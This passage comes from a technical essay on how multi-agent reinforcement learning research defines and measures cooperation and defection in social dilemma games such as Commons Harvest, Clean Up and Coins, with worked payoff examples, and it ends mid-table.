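which gives s < 0.6. Facing a defector, it prefers to cooperate if s < 0.8, so the limit is 0.6. If the defector's rate is 0.40 instead, the limit rises to about 0.71. The self-interest level thus depends on the labels too, and a more moderate defector makes the dilemma look harder to resolve.

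In games too complex for such a calculation, Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training. They first trained each agent alone and gradually added players, while every agent kept its full reward. In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four sustained the apples, but groups of five to seven depleted them. They then lowered s in steps, with 9,000 episodes of training at each step and five independent runs. They chose the largest s for which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they had measured.

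In Commons Harvest, the seven agents' total reward rose abruptly from 295 when each kept a share s = 0.33 of its own reward to 540 at s = 0.29. In Clean Up, the best total was 4,613, at s = 0.25. The total of 4,173 at s = 0.29 was just low enough to count as worse under the paper's test. The estimated self-interest level is therefore between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. At 0.29, an agent that picks an apple keeps 0.29 of the reward, and each of the other six receives about 0.12.

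For the diagrams, Willis and colleagues trained new groups of seven, starting from agents that had learned each game alone. Agents trained with s = 1 served as defectors and agents trained with s = $s^*$ as cooperators. They formed every mix from no cooperators to seven and played each for 225 episodes, which makes 1,800 episodes per game. A game passed as a Markov social dilemma if it met three conditions:

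1. The group's total reward is higher when an agent cooperates than when it defects.
2. For every agent, there is at least one combination of partners with which it earns more by defecting.
3. Every agent prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Commons Harvest met all three. The total rose with each additional cooperator, but an agent earned more by defecting however many others cooperated. Defectors typically ate the last apple in a patch, while cooperators were more restrained.

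Clean Up also passed, although its labels reflect a smaller difference in behaviour. Both groups tended to clean the river, but the cooperators typically started at a lower level of pollution. The total jumped between one cooperator and two because at least two agents must clean at once to reduce the pollution. These defectors cleaned late rather than never, so the result concerns a different form of free-riding from the one Hughes and colleagues tested.

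The main weakness of these tests is that they used only one training run for each label. The 225 episodes average out chance events during play, but they can't show whether another selfish run would have produced the same behaviour. Some of the measured advantage of mutual cooperation could also come from familiarity. The agents in a run learn together, so an all-cooperator group drawn from one run consists of agents that have adapted to each other, whereas a mixed group includes agents that did not train together. Drawing the members of each group from several runs would address both concerns, and Willis and colleagues had five runs for each condition.

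Guo and colleagues obtained a different result for the open version of Commons Harvest in *SocialJax*. They trained their cooperators on a fully common reward rather than a partly shared one. Over 30 episodes, the diagram showed fear without greed, because an agent did better by cooperating if everyone else cooperated. A single defector caused severe losses for the others by taking the last apples from patch after patch. The two studies also used different maps and software, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. Readers can't tell from the name "Commons Harvest" alone whether a lone defector profits.

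### Externality Mushrooms

The rules of the third game that Willis and colleagues tested seem to create a clear social dilemma. Five agents walk around eating mushrooms. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, shared equally among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3, shared among everyone except the eater. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. So an agent choosing between red and green seems to choose between 1 for itself and 0.4 for each agent, including itself. Red is the selfish choice, although green is worth twice as much to the group.

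The total fell slightly, however, as agents exchanged more of their reward, which led Willis and colleagues to suspect that there was no dilemma to resolve. Since sharing had not produced better cooperators, they chose the labels another way. For cooperators, they used agents from the run in which they had gradually added players, because these agents earned the highest total. For defectors, they trained new agents in the full game from the start. Both groups learned with s = 1, so the "cooperators" were as selfish in training as the "defectors", but the cooperators ate more of the mushrooms that benefit the group.

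The diagram failed the test because the total was highest with one defector in the group, which violates the condition that an additional cooperator always raises it. Agents also generally earned more reward themselves by using the cooperative policy.

The reason is that eating a mushroom causes more of the same colour to appear. An agent that eats a green one gives up 0.6 immediately, but its neighbours later find and eat the new green mushrooms, and it receives a share of each. According to Willis and colleagues, this makes green the better choice even for a purely selfish agent.

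Agents trained in the full game did not learn this because the benefit arrives many steps later and through the actions of others. Agents that started with fewer players had an easier task. For an agent alone, a green mushroom is worth 2 and a red one 1. With two players, they are worth the same to the eater, and with five, the green one is worth 0.4. These agents therefore learned to eat green mushrooms while the benefit was obvious, and kept doing so as the group grew. The agents trained in the full game ate red ones almost exclusively and earned little. Their behaviour looked selfish, but they would have earned more by switching to green ones.

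If a policy was trained to maximise its own reward, but another available policy earns more with the same partners, the training did not find the best selfish policy. The researcher should train the defectors for longer, or from a different starting point, before drawing conclusions from the payoffs. Otherwise, mutual defection could look harmful and cooperation valuable only because the agents never learned the game well.

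Willis and colleagues conclude that Externality Mushrooms is not a Markov social dilemma. But they define a dilemma as a game together with two sets of policies, so their result shows only that the game is not a dilemma with these labels. Guo and colleagues found a dilemma in the *SocialJax* version of Mushrooms, where agents had reason to defect if some of the others did. Their cooperators ate about 20 blue mushrooms, and their defectors ate 4. Sharing rewards also raised the total in that version, from 232 to as much as 415. Guo and colleagues' label thus picks out agents that give up reward for others, while Willis and colleagues' picks out agents that had found a profitable selfish strategy.

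### Cooperators that seldom succeed

Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, repeat the two-threshold definition but then label policies by how they were trained. Their game is a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. Two agents that reach the stag together get 25 each, an agent that reaches it alone gets −1, and an agent that steps onto a plant gets 2. An episode ends once both agents have received a reward. The game has eight versions, which differ in whether the agents and the stag start in fixed or random positions and whether the stag approaches the nearest agent or moves at random.

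In three of the four versions with a randomly moving stag, ordinary selfish training produced agents that almost always gathered plants. Yasir and colleagues called these policies defectors. To get cooperators for the same versions, they first trained agents with no reward for plants and a penalty of 0.5 per step, then restored the original rewards and trained them for the same length of time. The table shows player 1's payoffs, averaged over 5,000 episodes.

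| Version | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents start at random, stag starts in the centre | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 |
| Agents and stag both start at random | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Agents and stag both start in fixed positions | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 |

All three are Stag Hunts, with fear but no greed. A pair that always hunted together would earn 25 each, but these cooperators earned between 8 and 15. If nearly every episode between them ended with either a joint hunt or two plants, they hunted together in about 38%, 28% and 58% of episodes respectively. A threshold of 50% joint hunts would have labelled only the last group as cooperative. The other two would have gone unlabelled or, with a high enough threshold for defection, counted as defectors.

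A threshold based on the number of joint hunts would not necessarily be better, because it would penalise agents that try to hunt but fail. An agent chasing the stag may step onto a plant by accident, which ends its chance to hunt, and a stag that moves at random is hard to reach at the same moment as a partner. Counting how often an agent moves towards the stag while its partner is also free to hunt would measure its willingness to hunt more directly.

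The thresholds affect the result less here than in the lake. If the cooperators always hunted successfully and the defectors always gathered plants, the payoffs would be R = 25, S = −1, T = 2 and P = 2, and the game would still be a Stag Hunt. A stricter threshold would raise R considerably without changing the kind of dilemma. Yasir and colleagues' conclusion that the game is a Stag Hunt is therefore fairly secure, but the size of R depends partly on how well their cooperators had learned to hunt.

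These matrices satisfy the inequalities of Leibo and colleagues but would fail the first condition of Willis and colleagues. Two defectors earn about 3.8 to 4.0 in total. If one switches to the cooperative policy, the total falls to between 2.3 and 2.5, because the lone hunter is often hurt and its partner gains nothing. So even when researchers agree on the labels, whether this game counts as a social dilemma depends on which definition they use.

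## Defining cooperation by its effect on returns

A behaviour metric obliges the researcher to decide in advance which behaviour matters, such as firing a beam or eating the last apple in a patch. The alternative is to start from the returns and call policies cooperative if they make the players' joint return as large as possible, whatever actions that takes. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, define a cooperative pair of policies, starting from state s, as one that maximises

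$$V_1^{\pi_1,\pi_2}(s) + V_2^{\pi_1,\pi_2}(s).$$

In Coins, an agent gets a reward of 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The total reward is therefore highest when each agent takes only coins of its own colour. This definition is appealing because agents that learn from the summed reward can discover this, so the researcher doesn't have to know it beforehand.

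Lerer and Peysakhovich call a game a social dilemma if no cooperative pair of policies is an equilibrium, meaning that in every such pair at least one player could earn more by changing its own policy. This excludes the Stag Hunt, because when both players hunt stag, neither gains by switching. Leibo and colleagues include the Stag Hunt because a player may defect out of fear that the other will.

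It also guarantees part of the earlier test, apart from ties. In a symmetric game, if the cooperative pair has the highest possible total, then 2R is at least as large as both 2P and T + S. Unless either comparison is a tie, the game can fail the test only if R is not greater than S or if the players lack the required motive to defect.

### Measuring a defection by what the partner gains

Lerer and Peysakhovich used the definition to build approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), an agent that evaluates its partner during a game. The agent uses two policies learned in training. The cooperative policy was learned while both agents received the sum of their rewards, and the defecting policy while each agent received only its own reward.

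The agent also needs a Q function, which gives a player's expected long-run return if it takes a particular action now and both players follow given policies afterwards. Suppose the partner, player 2, takes action $a_2$ in state s. The agent computes

$$d = Q_2^{CC}(s, a_2) - Q_2^{CC}(s, \pi_2^C(s)),$$

where CC means that both players follow the cooperative policies from the next step on. This "debit" is what the partner gains by departing from the cooperative policy once. If the departure makes no difference to the partner's long-run return, the debit is zero.

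In the experiments, the agent estimates the debit by simulation. It runs two batches of copies of the game for a fixed number of steps. One batch starts with the action the partner actually took, the other with the action the cooperative policy recommends, and both continue with cooperative play. The difference in the partner's average reward is the estimate. The switching rule then works as follows:

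1. Start with the cooperative policy and a running total W of zero.
2. After each of the partner's actions, add the estimated debit to W.
3. If W exceeds a threshold, find a number of steps k such that k steps of mutual defection would cost the partner more than $\alpha W$, where $\alpha$ is greater than 1.
4. Follow the defecting policy for k steps, then reset W and return to cooperation.

A higher threshold makes the agent more tolerant of errors in its estimates, but also lets a partner cheat a little without consequences. A higher $\alpha$ makes the partner lose more by defecting, but also makes a mistaken punishment more damaging.

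The two-harvester example shows why the calculation has to include later steps. Suppose both players take 0.25 of the stock each step and the lake is at its long-run level of 0.5. The partner then takes 0.35 of the stock for one step, so it catches 0.175 instead of 0.125, an immediate gain of 0.05. The stock falls to 0.45, and the partner catches about 0.027 less in total while the stock recovers. The debit is therefore about 0.023, less than half the immediate gain.

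Suppose the agent punishes by raising its rate to the selfish 1/3 and the partner does the same. In the first step, the partner catches more than under cooperation, because it takes a larger share of a lake that is still fairly full. It catches less later because the stock is depleted. Without discounting, one step of punishment lowers the partner's return by about 0.007, two steps by 0.018 and three steps by 0.029. If $\alpha$ is 1.2, the punishment has to lower the partner's return by more than 0.028, so it lasts three steps.

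Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that the rule works in an idealised case. If the agent knows all the values exactly and mutual defection lowers returns enough in every state, a fully informed partner does best by cooperating whenever the agent is cooperating.

### Coins, Pong and outcome-equivalent policies

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in Coins, played on a five-by-five grid, and in the Pong Player's Dilemma, a version of the video game Pong. When a player scores in this version, that player gets 1 point and the other loses 2, so the best joint result is for nobody to score. Agents trained selfishly competed for points, while agents trained on the summed reward gently hit the ball back and forth.

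The comparison includes an agent called Grim, which cooperates until its partner takes any action other than the one Grim's cooperative policy would have chosen, and defects from then on. The table shows the average reward per game of Coins for the agent named on the left.

| Agent | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against amTFT | Against Grim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 68 | −56 | 65 | −56 |
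| Defector | 109 | 2 | 32 | 3 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 | −14 |
| Grim | 109 | 2 | 33 | 2 |

The returns of pure cooperators and defectors form an empirical payoff matrix with R = 68, S = −56, T = 109 and P = 2, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two amTFT agents earned 63 each, close to the 68 each that two pure cooperators earned. Two Grim agents earned 2 each, the same as two defectors. Grim played like a defector even against a pure cooperator, earning 109 and leaving its partner with −56.

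Grim failed because many different policies cooperate equally well. If a coin lies two squares to the right and one square up, an agent can reach it in three steps by three different routes. These routes are outcome-equivalent if they give every player the same expected return. A partner that goes up first is still cooperating, but a Grim agent that would have gone right first starts to defect. Even if two cooperators chose the same action at 99% of steps, they would have less than a 1% chance of matching at every step for 500 steps, the average length of a training game. Under amTFT, a harmless detour produces an expected debit of zero.

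The result is strong evidence against judging a partner by comparing each action with a script, but weaker evidence against behaviour metrics in general, because Grim is a very crude one. A simple alternative, the share of an agent's coins that are its own colour, would also have ignored the route the agent took and required no simulation.

The table also shows that a partner earned more against amTFT by cooperating (65) than by defecting (32), whereas against a pure cooperator it earned 68 by cooperating and 109 by defecting. When Lerer and Peysakhovich let a new selfish agent learn Coins against each type, it learned to exploit the pure cooperator and to cooperate with amTFT. The amTFT agent still lost 14 points a game to defectors, partly because it tries to cooperate again after every punishment.

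In Pong, two amTFT agents lost 2 points each per game, compared with 1 for two cooperators and 7 for two defectors or two Grim agents. The evidence on incentives is less consistent in Pong. The paper's summary says that amTFT's partner does 2.5 points better by cooperating than by defecting, but in the full tournament results the partner loses 4 points whether it cooperates or defects.

### Expected and realised returns

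The debit depends on an action's likely consequences, and estimating it requires seeing the partner's actions and simulating the game. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses a simpler agent that considers only its own past rewards. The agent cooperates while its total reward stays above a threshold, set between the total it would expect with a cooperative partner and the total it would expect with a defecting one.

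This method works even when the partner is out of sight. In the game Fishery, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. A young fish is worth 1 to the agent that catches it, but if it swims to the other side, it matures and is worth 3 there. Catching a young fish therefore earns the agent 1 and deprives the partner of up to 3. The reward-based agents cooperated with cooperators and avoided full exploitation by defectors.

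Luck can mislead a reward-based agent. Peysakhovich and Lerer changed the Pong game so that a player who concedes a point loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses nothing, which keeps the expected loss at 2. In ordinary Pong, the agent's partner gained 3.3 points by cooperating instead of defecting. In the risky version, cooperating left the partner 5.7 points worse off than defecting, because the agent often noticed defection too late in games of 1,000 steps. With amTFT, the partner gained 2.6 points by cooperating in ordinary Pong and 2.5 in the risky version.

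A researcher who labels policies after the fact can average over thousands of episodes, so bad luck matters less than it does to an agent inside one game. The experiment still shows that the label should depend on a policy's expected effect on returns, because a small sample of realised rewards may be far from that expectation.

### Cooperative policies that do not fit together

The definition applies to pairs of policies, and a policy in a cooperative pair may not be cooperative on its own. In the two-harvester example, the total return is H(1 − H), where H is the sum of the two rates, so any two rates that sum to 0.5 maximise it.

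| Rate of player 1 | Rate of player 2 | Payoff of player 1 | Payoff of player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, each player's rate belongs to an optimal pair, but the two rates together empty the lake. A rate of 0.40, the defector's rate in one of the earlier payoff matrices, also belongs to an optimal pair. If a player with this rate meets an amTFT agent whose training ended with both players at 0.25, the agent computes a positive debit and punishes the player, although both learned only to raise the joint return.

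Lerer and Peysakhovich exclude these cases by assuming that cooperative policies are exchangeable, meaning that any cooperative policy for one player forms an optimal pair with any cooperative policy for the other, and every such pair divides the total in the same way. They reply that when this assumption fails, the players have a coordination problem as well as a cooperation problem, and how to solve it often depends on context. The assumption is a reasonable way to limit a study, and it suits Coins, where avoiding the other player's coins works with every partner who does the same. But a researcher who applies the definition to a new game has to check the assumption, for example by pairing cooperators from separate training runs.

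Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, call an individual policy cooperative if it forms an optimal pair with at least one partner, and uncooperative otherwise. In the lake, every rate from 0 to 0.5 is cooperative by this definition, since a player at rate h forms an optimal pair with a partner at 0.5 − h. This includes the selfish equilibrium rate of 1/3, which is optimal beside a partner at 1/6. Two players at 1/3 would therefore both count as cooperators, although they earn less than two players at 0.25.

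If a policy had to be optimal with every cooperative partner, no rate would qualify. A workable compromise for a symmetric game is to require that a policy be optimal when it plays a copy of itself. In the lake, only a rate of 0.25 passes this test. The test is too strict where cooperation requires different roles, as in Clean Up, unless identical agents can decide during the game which of them will clean.

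The loose definition causes no trouble in the basic Stag Hunt that Nguyen and colleagues study, where the total is highest only if both players hunt the stag. They still label policies by behaviour in their experiments. On a four-by-four grid, they count an agent that hunts the stag as cooperative, even if its partner hunts a hare. An agent that hunts a hare counts as uncooperative, and one that hunts neither counts as unknown. In a harder game called Island, agents can fight a beast together for a reward of 300 or collect treasures worth 10 for themselves. An agent counts as cooperative if it attacks the beast at least once in an episode, even if it spends the rest of the episode collecting treasure.

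Nguyen and colleagues use these labels both to describe their results and to calculate a penalty during training. An agent incurs the penalty when its partner receives less than the agent believes the partner expected. A mislabelled policy would therefore change what the agents learn.

### The choice of welfare function

The sum is the utilitarian welfare function, one of several rules for combining the players' returns. The egalitarian function takes the lowest return, and the Nash function multiplies the players' gains over what each would get without an agreement. In the original lake, the egalitarian and Nash functions both select 0.25 each, so either would remove the ambiguity that the sum leaves.

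When the players are unequal, the three functions can conflict. Suppose player 1 sells its fish at a price of 2, player 2 sells at a price of 1, and both get nothing without an agreement. The payoffs are then $2h_1(1 - H)$ and $h_2(1 - H)$.

| Welfare function | Rate of player 1 | Rate of player 2 | Payoff of player 1 | Payoff of player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
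| Nash | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Egalitarian | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Player 2 cooperates under the utilitarian definition only by not fishing at all, and under the egalitarian definition by harvesting at 1/3, as a selfish player would. If player 1 follows the utilitarian definition and player 2 the egalitarian one, player 1 harvests at 0.5 and earns 0.167, while player 2 harvests at 1/3 and earns 0.056. Two selfish players would have earned 0.222 and 0.111, so both players are worse off than if neither had tried to cooperate.

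Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, found this kind of failure in trained agents. They built a version of Coins in which two coins appear at once. The players can take one coin only together, and only the player of the matching colour can take the other. Their total return is highest if they always take the shared coin, but one player benefits more from it. Under a welfare function that penalises inequality, the disadvantaged player may sometimes take its own coin.

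Stastny and colleagues trained versions of amTFT with each of these aims. When agents with different aims met, they punished some of each other's moves as defection, although both were pursuing an impartial welfare function. Their joint performance was much worse than that of agents trained together. The drop was only mild when agents from separate runs shared a welfare function. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and ordinary Coins, which have one obvious form of cooperation, separately trained agents typically cooperated.

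Two players can also fail to cooperate without any debit arising. In another of their games, the players earn 4 and 1 if both choose B, 2 and 2 if both choose S, and nothing if they choose differently. Coordinating on B gives the higher total payoff, while coordinating on S gives the higher minimum payoff. A player who insists on S while the other insists on B gains nothing from the mismatch, so amTFT detects no defection to punish, and both keep earning zero.

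The remedy is to give each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. Before punishing its partner, an agent checks whether the partner is merely following a different welfare function, and if so, it picks again from its own set. In the tests of the B and S game, coordination failed only when the two sets did not overlap. The drawback is that a partner that accepts only one welfare function can take advantage of an agent that accepts either, since the flexible agent ends up following the one its partner accepts.

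### Players with unequal rewards

*Fairness over Equality* shows that a fairness rule can encourage defection when players differ. In one example, two prisoners face the usual dilemma, but the second has a prior conviction that adds five years to every sentence. If the first stays silent and the second confesses, the first gets three years and the second gets five. Judged by raw sentences, the first prisoner seems better off, despite being betrayed. The paper therefore rescales each player's payoffs so that the player's worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1. The silent prisoner then scores 0 and the one who confessed scores 1.

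The study tested this in Harvest with five agents that earned 1.5 per apple and five that earned 0.5. Among agents trained to dislike raw inequality, the low earners under one method stopped moving altogether, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. Under another method, the low earners targeted the high earners with their beams, because removing them narrowed the gap. If a researcher used raw equality as the welfare function, those shots would count as a contribution to welfare.

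After rescaling, the high earners no longer spent more time out of the game than the low earners. The rescaled method also changed how agents obtained information about one another, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of rescaling. Another limitation is that an agent doesn't know its true reward range during training, so it uses the highest and lowest smoothed rewards it has had so far in the episode. An agent exploited from the start would therefore measure its success only against rewards it received while being exploited.

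The sum of returns also has a problem in the paper's unequal version of Coins. The high earner gets 1.5 for any coin, and the low earner loses 1 when the high earner takes one of its coins. Such a theft adds 0.5 to the total, the same amount the low earner would have added by collecting the coin itself. The high earner is therefore equally cooperative by this measure whether it steals the coin or leaves it for the low earner. The study measures cooperation there by behaviour, using the share of collected coins that match the agent's own colour, which does detect the theft.

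### A dilemma without labelled policies

Some of these difficulties disappear if the researcher wants to classify the game and not the agents. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, use the price of anarchy, which compares the best possible total return with the total in the worst equilibrium:

$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{\text{highest total return of any joint policy}}{\text{lowest total return of any equilibrium}}.$$

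By this definition, a Markov game is a social dilemma if this ratio is above 1. The test does not require sets of cooperative and defecting policies, and it allows for games with several equilibria.

In the lake, the selfish equilibrium, where each player harvests at a rate of 1/3, has a total return of 0.222, which gives a ratio of 0.25/0.222 = 1.125. But both players harvesting at a rate of 1 is also an equilibrium, because the lake empties even if one of them changes its rate, so neither can improve its long-run average of zero. This equilibrium makes the ratio infinite. Both ratios indicate a dilemma, but the size of the ratio depends on whether one counts an equilibrium that selfish learners may never reach.

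The ratio can also exceed 1 without any conflict of interest. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Both prefer A, but both choosing B is also an equilibrium, with half the best total, so the price of anarchy is at least 2. The players may fail to coordinate, but neither has any reason to exploit the other. Negative returns cause a different error. In the Pong Player's Dilemma, the best total is 0 and two defectors lose 14 between them. The ratio is 0, so the test does not classify the game as a social dilemma, although it was designed to be one. Using the difference between the totals instead of their ratio would avoid this error.

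Duque and colleagues applied the test to InvestESG, a simulation in which companies decide how much capital to spend on limiting climate change and investors decide which companies to fund. With the default settings, the estimated ratio was close to 1. Even investors who effectively ignored their own profits barely changed the outcome. Duque and colleagues attribute this to how little each unit of spending reduced climate risk. A social dilemma arises only when spending is effective enough to be worthwhile for the group, but not so effective that selfish companies spend anyway. They created this dilemma in the full simulation by making spending 70 times as effective.

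Every definition that refers to a maximum also has a practical limit, because training may not find that maximum. Duque and colleagues trained agents on the summed reward, the method Lerer and Peysakhovich used to obtain cooperators. With more than two companies and two investors, these agents no longer found the best joint outcome; another learning method reached a higher total in the same game. Without that comparison, a researcher might have called the summed-reward agents cooperative by definition and would have underestimated the price of anarchy.

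### When each definition serves better

Lerer and Peysakhovich defend the sum as a natural choice for symmetric games such as theirs. They acknowledge that people also care about inequality and social norms, and point out that their method works with another objective if the researcher replaces the reward used to train the cooperative policy. This answers the objection that the sum is the wrong target, but it doesn't help when two designers choose different targets, as the agents of Stastny and colleagues did.

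The two kinds of definition can disagree even in a symmetric game with a single target. Suppose a player's partner in the original lake harvests at 0.25. If the player harvests at 1/3, it lowers the total return by 0.007 compared with the optimum. If it harvests at 0.1, it lowers the total by 0.023, more than three times as much, because fish go uncaught. Harvesting at 0.1 therefore looks more cooperative than harvesting at 1/3 when judged by the harvesting rate, but less cooperative when judged by the total return. The debit still distinguishes the player at 0.1 from a defector, because the player's restraint lowers its own return.

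I think a value-based definition is better when there are many equivalent ways to cooperate, the researcher can simulate the game accurately, and separately trained cooperators do well together. It is especially useful for an agent that must respond to an unfamiliar partner, because the agent can tell from the debit whether a punishment is due and how large it needs to be.

A behaviour metric is better when nobody knows the best joint outcome, when the players' rewards are hard to compare, or when the question is whether a certain behaviour leads to a social dilemma. Answering that last question requires a measure that is independent of the returns.

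## Looking for other ways to defect and to cooperate

A behaviour metric measures only the kinds of behaviour its designer thought of. An agent may score well while defecting in a way the designer didn't foresee, or score badly while cooperating in an unfamiliar way.

Leibo and colleagues saw wolves cooperate in two ways in Wolfpack. Some met before the hunt, and others waited beside the prey. The number of wolves per capture doesn't distinguish the two, but the difference could matter when wolves from separate training runs are paired. If a wolf that learned to meet its partner in one corner of the map plays with one that learned to wait beside the prey, each may wait for the other in a different place. The pair would then catch nothing, although both learned to cooperate.

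Leibo and colleagues write that defection can also take several forms, which may differ in how much coordination they need and how hard they are to learn. A form that doesn't appear in one set of training runs may therefore still appear with longer training or a larger network.

### Different defections in the same game

| Game | Way of defecting | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | tagging the rival | observed in trained agents |
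| Gathering | cutting the rival off from apples without firing | constructed example |
| Commons Harvest | stripping patches of their last apples | observed in trained agents |
| Commons Harvest | driving others out of a territory | observed in trained agents |
| Clean Up | never cleaning | constructed: researchers imposed it |
| Clean Up | cleaning only once apples have stopped growing | observed in trained agents |

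An agent in Gathering might crowd out its rival by always standing between the rival and the next apple. If it never fired its beam, it would score as perfectly cooperative on beam use. A large share of the apples would suggest defection but not prove it, since a faster agent also collects more. Stronger evidence would be that the agent often passes up a nearer apple to block the rival's path.

Both defections in Commons Harvest appeared in one experiment. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Pérolat and colleagues trained twelve agents but let only one use a beam that removes its target for 25 steps. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it. It also earned more than the others, who generally exhausted the apples on the rest of the map.

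The tagger looks like the only cooperator in the group when measured by restraint alone, but the only defector when measured by beam use alone. The table applies both measures to four agents, using invented figures. The second and third agents resemble those in the experiment.

| Agent | Last apples taken | Rivals tagged | Restraint | Access for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful neighbour | 0 | 0 | pass | pass |
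| Territory holder | 0 | 30 | pass | fail |
| Peaceful stripper | 12 | 0 | fail | pass |
| Armed stripper | 12 | 30 | fail | fail |

Reporting the two measures separately distinguishes the territory holder from the peaceful stripper. Averaging them would give both the same score, although the territory holder leaves apples growing that nobody else can reach and the peaceful stripper destroys the apples.

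Tagging can even help the group. When all the agents could tag, they went through three phases in training. At first they collected plenty of apples and learned not to tag. After about 900 episodes they harvested so efficiently that they ran out of apples halfway through an episode, and at the low point they collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500 they tagged each other more and more, and their total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. Pérolat and colleagues explain that tagging temporarily removed agents from the game, so fewer were harvesting at any moment. A researcher who measured defection only by tagging would have recorded more defection as the group's return rose.

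The two-harvester example can reproduce this pattern. Suppose each player tries to take 0.25 of the stock and can hinder the other without penalty. A hindered player gets only half of the share it tries to take. The long-run payoffs are then as follows.

| | Neither hinders | Only player 1 hinders | Both hinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run stock | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Payoff of player 1 | 0.125 | 0.156 | 0.094 |
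| Payoff of player 2 | 0.125 | 0.078 | 0.094 |

With hindering as defection, R = 0.125, T = 0.156, S = 0.078 and P = 0.094, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players attempt to harvest at a rate of 0.25 in every case, so the attempted rate can't distinguish hindering from cooperating. Measures based on the remaining stock or on the share each player actually takes would be misleading, because they would rank two players who hinder each other as the most restrained pair. Hindering also gives a player a higher payoff than greed does. Hindering a cooperator yields 0.156, while the most a player can get by changing only its own rate against an unhindered partner at 0.25 is 0.141.

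### The specialist cleaner

A single measure can also make cooperators look like defectors. Willis and colleagues recorded one of their seven-player Clean Up groups before and after the agents learned to share rewards. Before sharing, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left when apples appeared, and returned only when pollution had stopped the apples from growing. After training with shared rewards, one of the three cleaned full time and harvested nothing. It still received part of the reward for every apple the others picked.

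Most of this group would probably fail a test that required every agent to do an equal share of the cleaning, and the cleaner would fail one that required every agent to collect apples. Yet the division of labour may be better for everyone, since agents lose time walking between the river and the orchard. Suppose the walk takes 15 steps and someone must be at the river throughout an episode of 2,000 steps. If two agents change places every 100 steps, they spend a combined 570 steps walking over the 19 changeovers, and they could avoid nearly all of this by specialising.

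The cleaner gains from the arrangement only because the agents share rewards. Without sharing, it would earn nothing while the other six benefited from its work. A researcher who finds a specialist should therefore check how much reward it receives as well as how much it cleans.

The opposite test is also useful. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a Clean Up scenario in which three visitors join four residents who clean a great deal and rarely eat. The total return is highest if the visitors just eat, and visitors who clean get a lower score. Counting cleaning actions would therefore classify the best visitors as free-riders. The suite's first version, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), includes a Clean Up test intended to expose "both free riders and overly altruistic policies".

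### The beam as punishment

Firing a beam counts as defection in Gathering, but in Harvest it can sustain cooperation. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes and colleagues gave agents a beam that fines its target instead of removing it. A hit reduces the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, while a miss has no penalty. Some agents were also built to be averse to earning less than others. One such agent in a group of five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined agents that overharvested.

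Each hit reduces the group's total reward by 51, so it benefits the group only if it leads to more than 51 extra apples. Hughes and colleagues call the resulting cooperation grossly inefficient because so much reward was lost to fines. In Cleanup, the same dislike of falling behind did not help. A fine can discourage an agent from picking too many apples, but it doesn't directly make cleaning more attractive.

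To tell punishment from aggression, a researcher needs to record whom an agent hits and what the target has just done. Suppose two agents each land 20 hits in 1,000 steps, and their rivals are overharvesting during 100 of those steps. An agent that ignores its rivals' conduct would land about 2 of its 20 hits during those 100 steps. If one agent lands 17 hits during them and the other lands 2, the first is probably responding to overharvesting and the second is not.

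Even well-timed hits don't show that an agent recognises defection. The agents in this study reacted to earning less than others, and overharvesters tend to earn more. Hughes and colleagues suggest two other reasons why defectors may get hit most: avoiding the punisher may happen to be cooperative in Harvest, and punishers may avoid hitting each other for fear of retaliation. In the unequal version of Harvest described earlier, low earners targeted high earners, whose apples were worth more. A useful control is a rival that earns more than the others but never overharvests. An agent that still fires at it is reacting to the gap in earnings.

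### Policies whose label changes with the partner

Since an average over a panel of partners hides conditional cooperators, it is better to keep each policy's whole profile,

$$\bigl(\alpha(\pi,\rho_1),\ \alpha(\pi,\rho_2),\ \dots,\ \alpha(\pi,\rho_K)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha(\pi,\rho_k)$ is the policy's score beside the fixed partner $\rho_k$.

The Coins scenarios of Agapiou and colleagues provide suitable partners. One partner takes only coins of its own colour, and another takes every coin. A third, a harsh reciprocator, cooperates until the other player takes one coin of the wrong colour, then takes every coin for 100 steps. The table shows how four policies would behave after settling into play with each partner.

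| Policy | Beside a cooperator | Beside a defector | Beside a harsh reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
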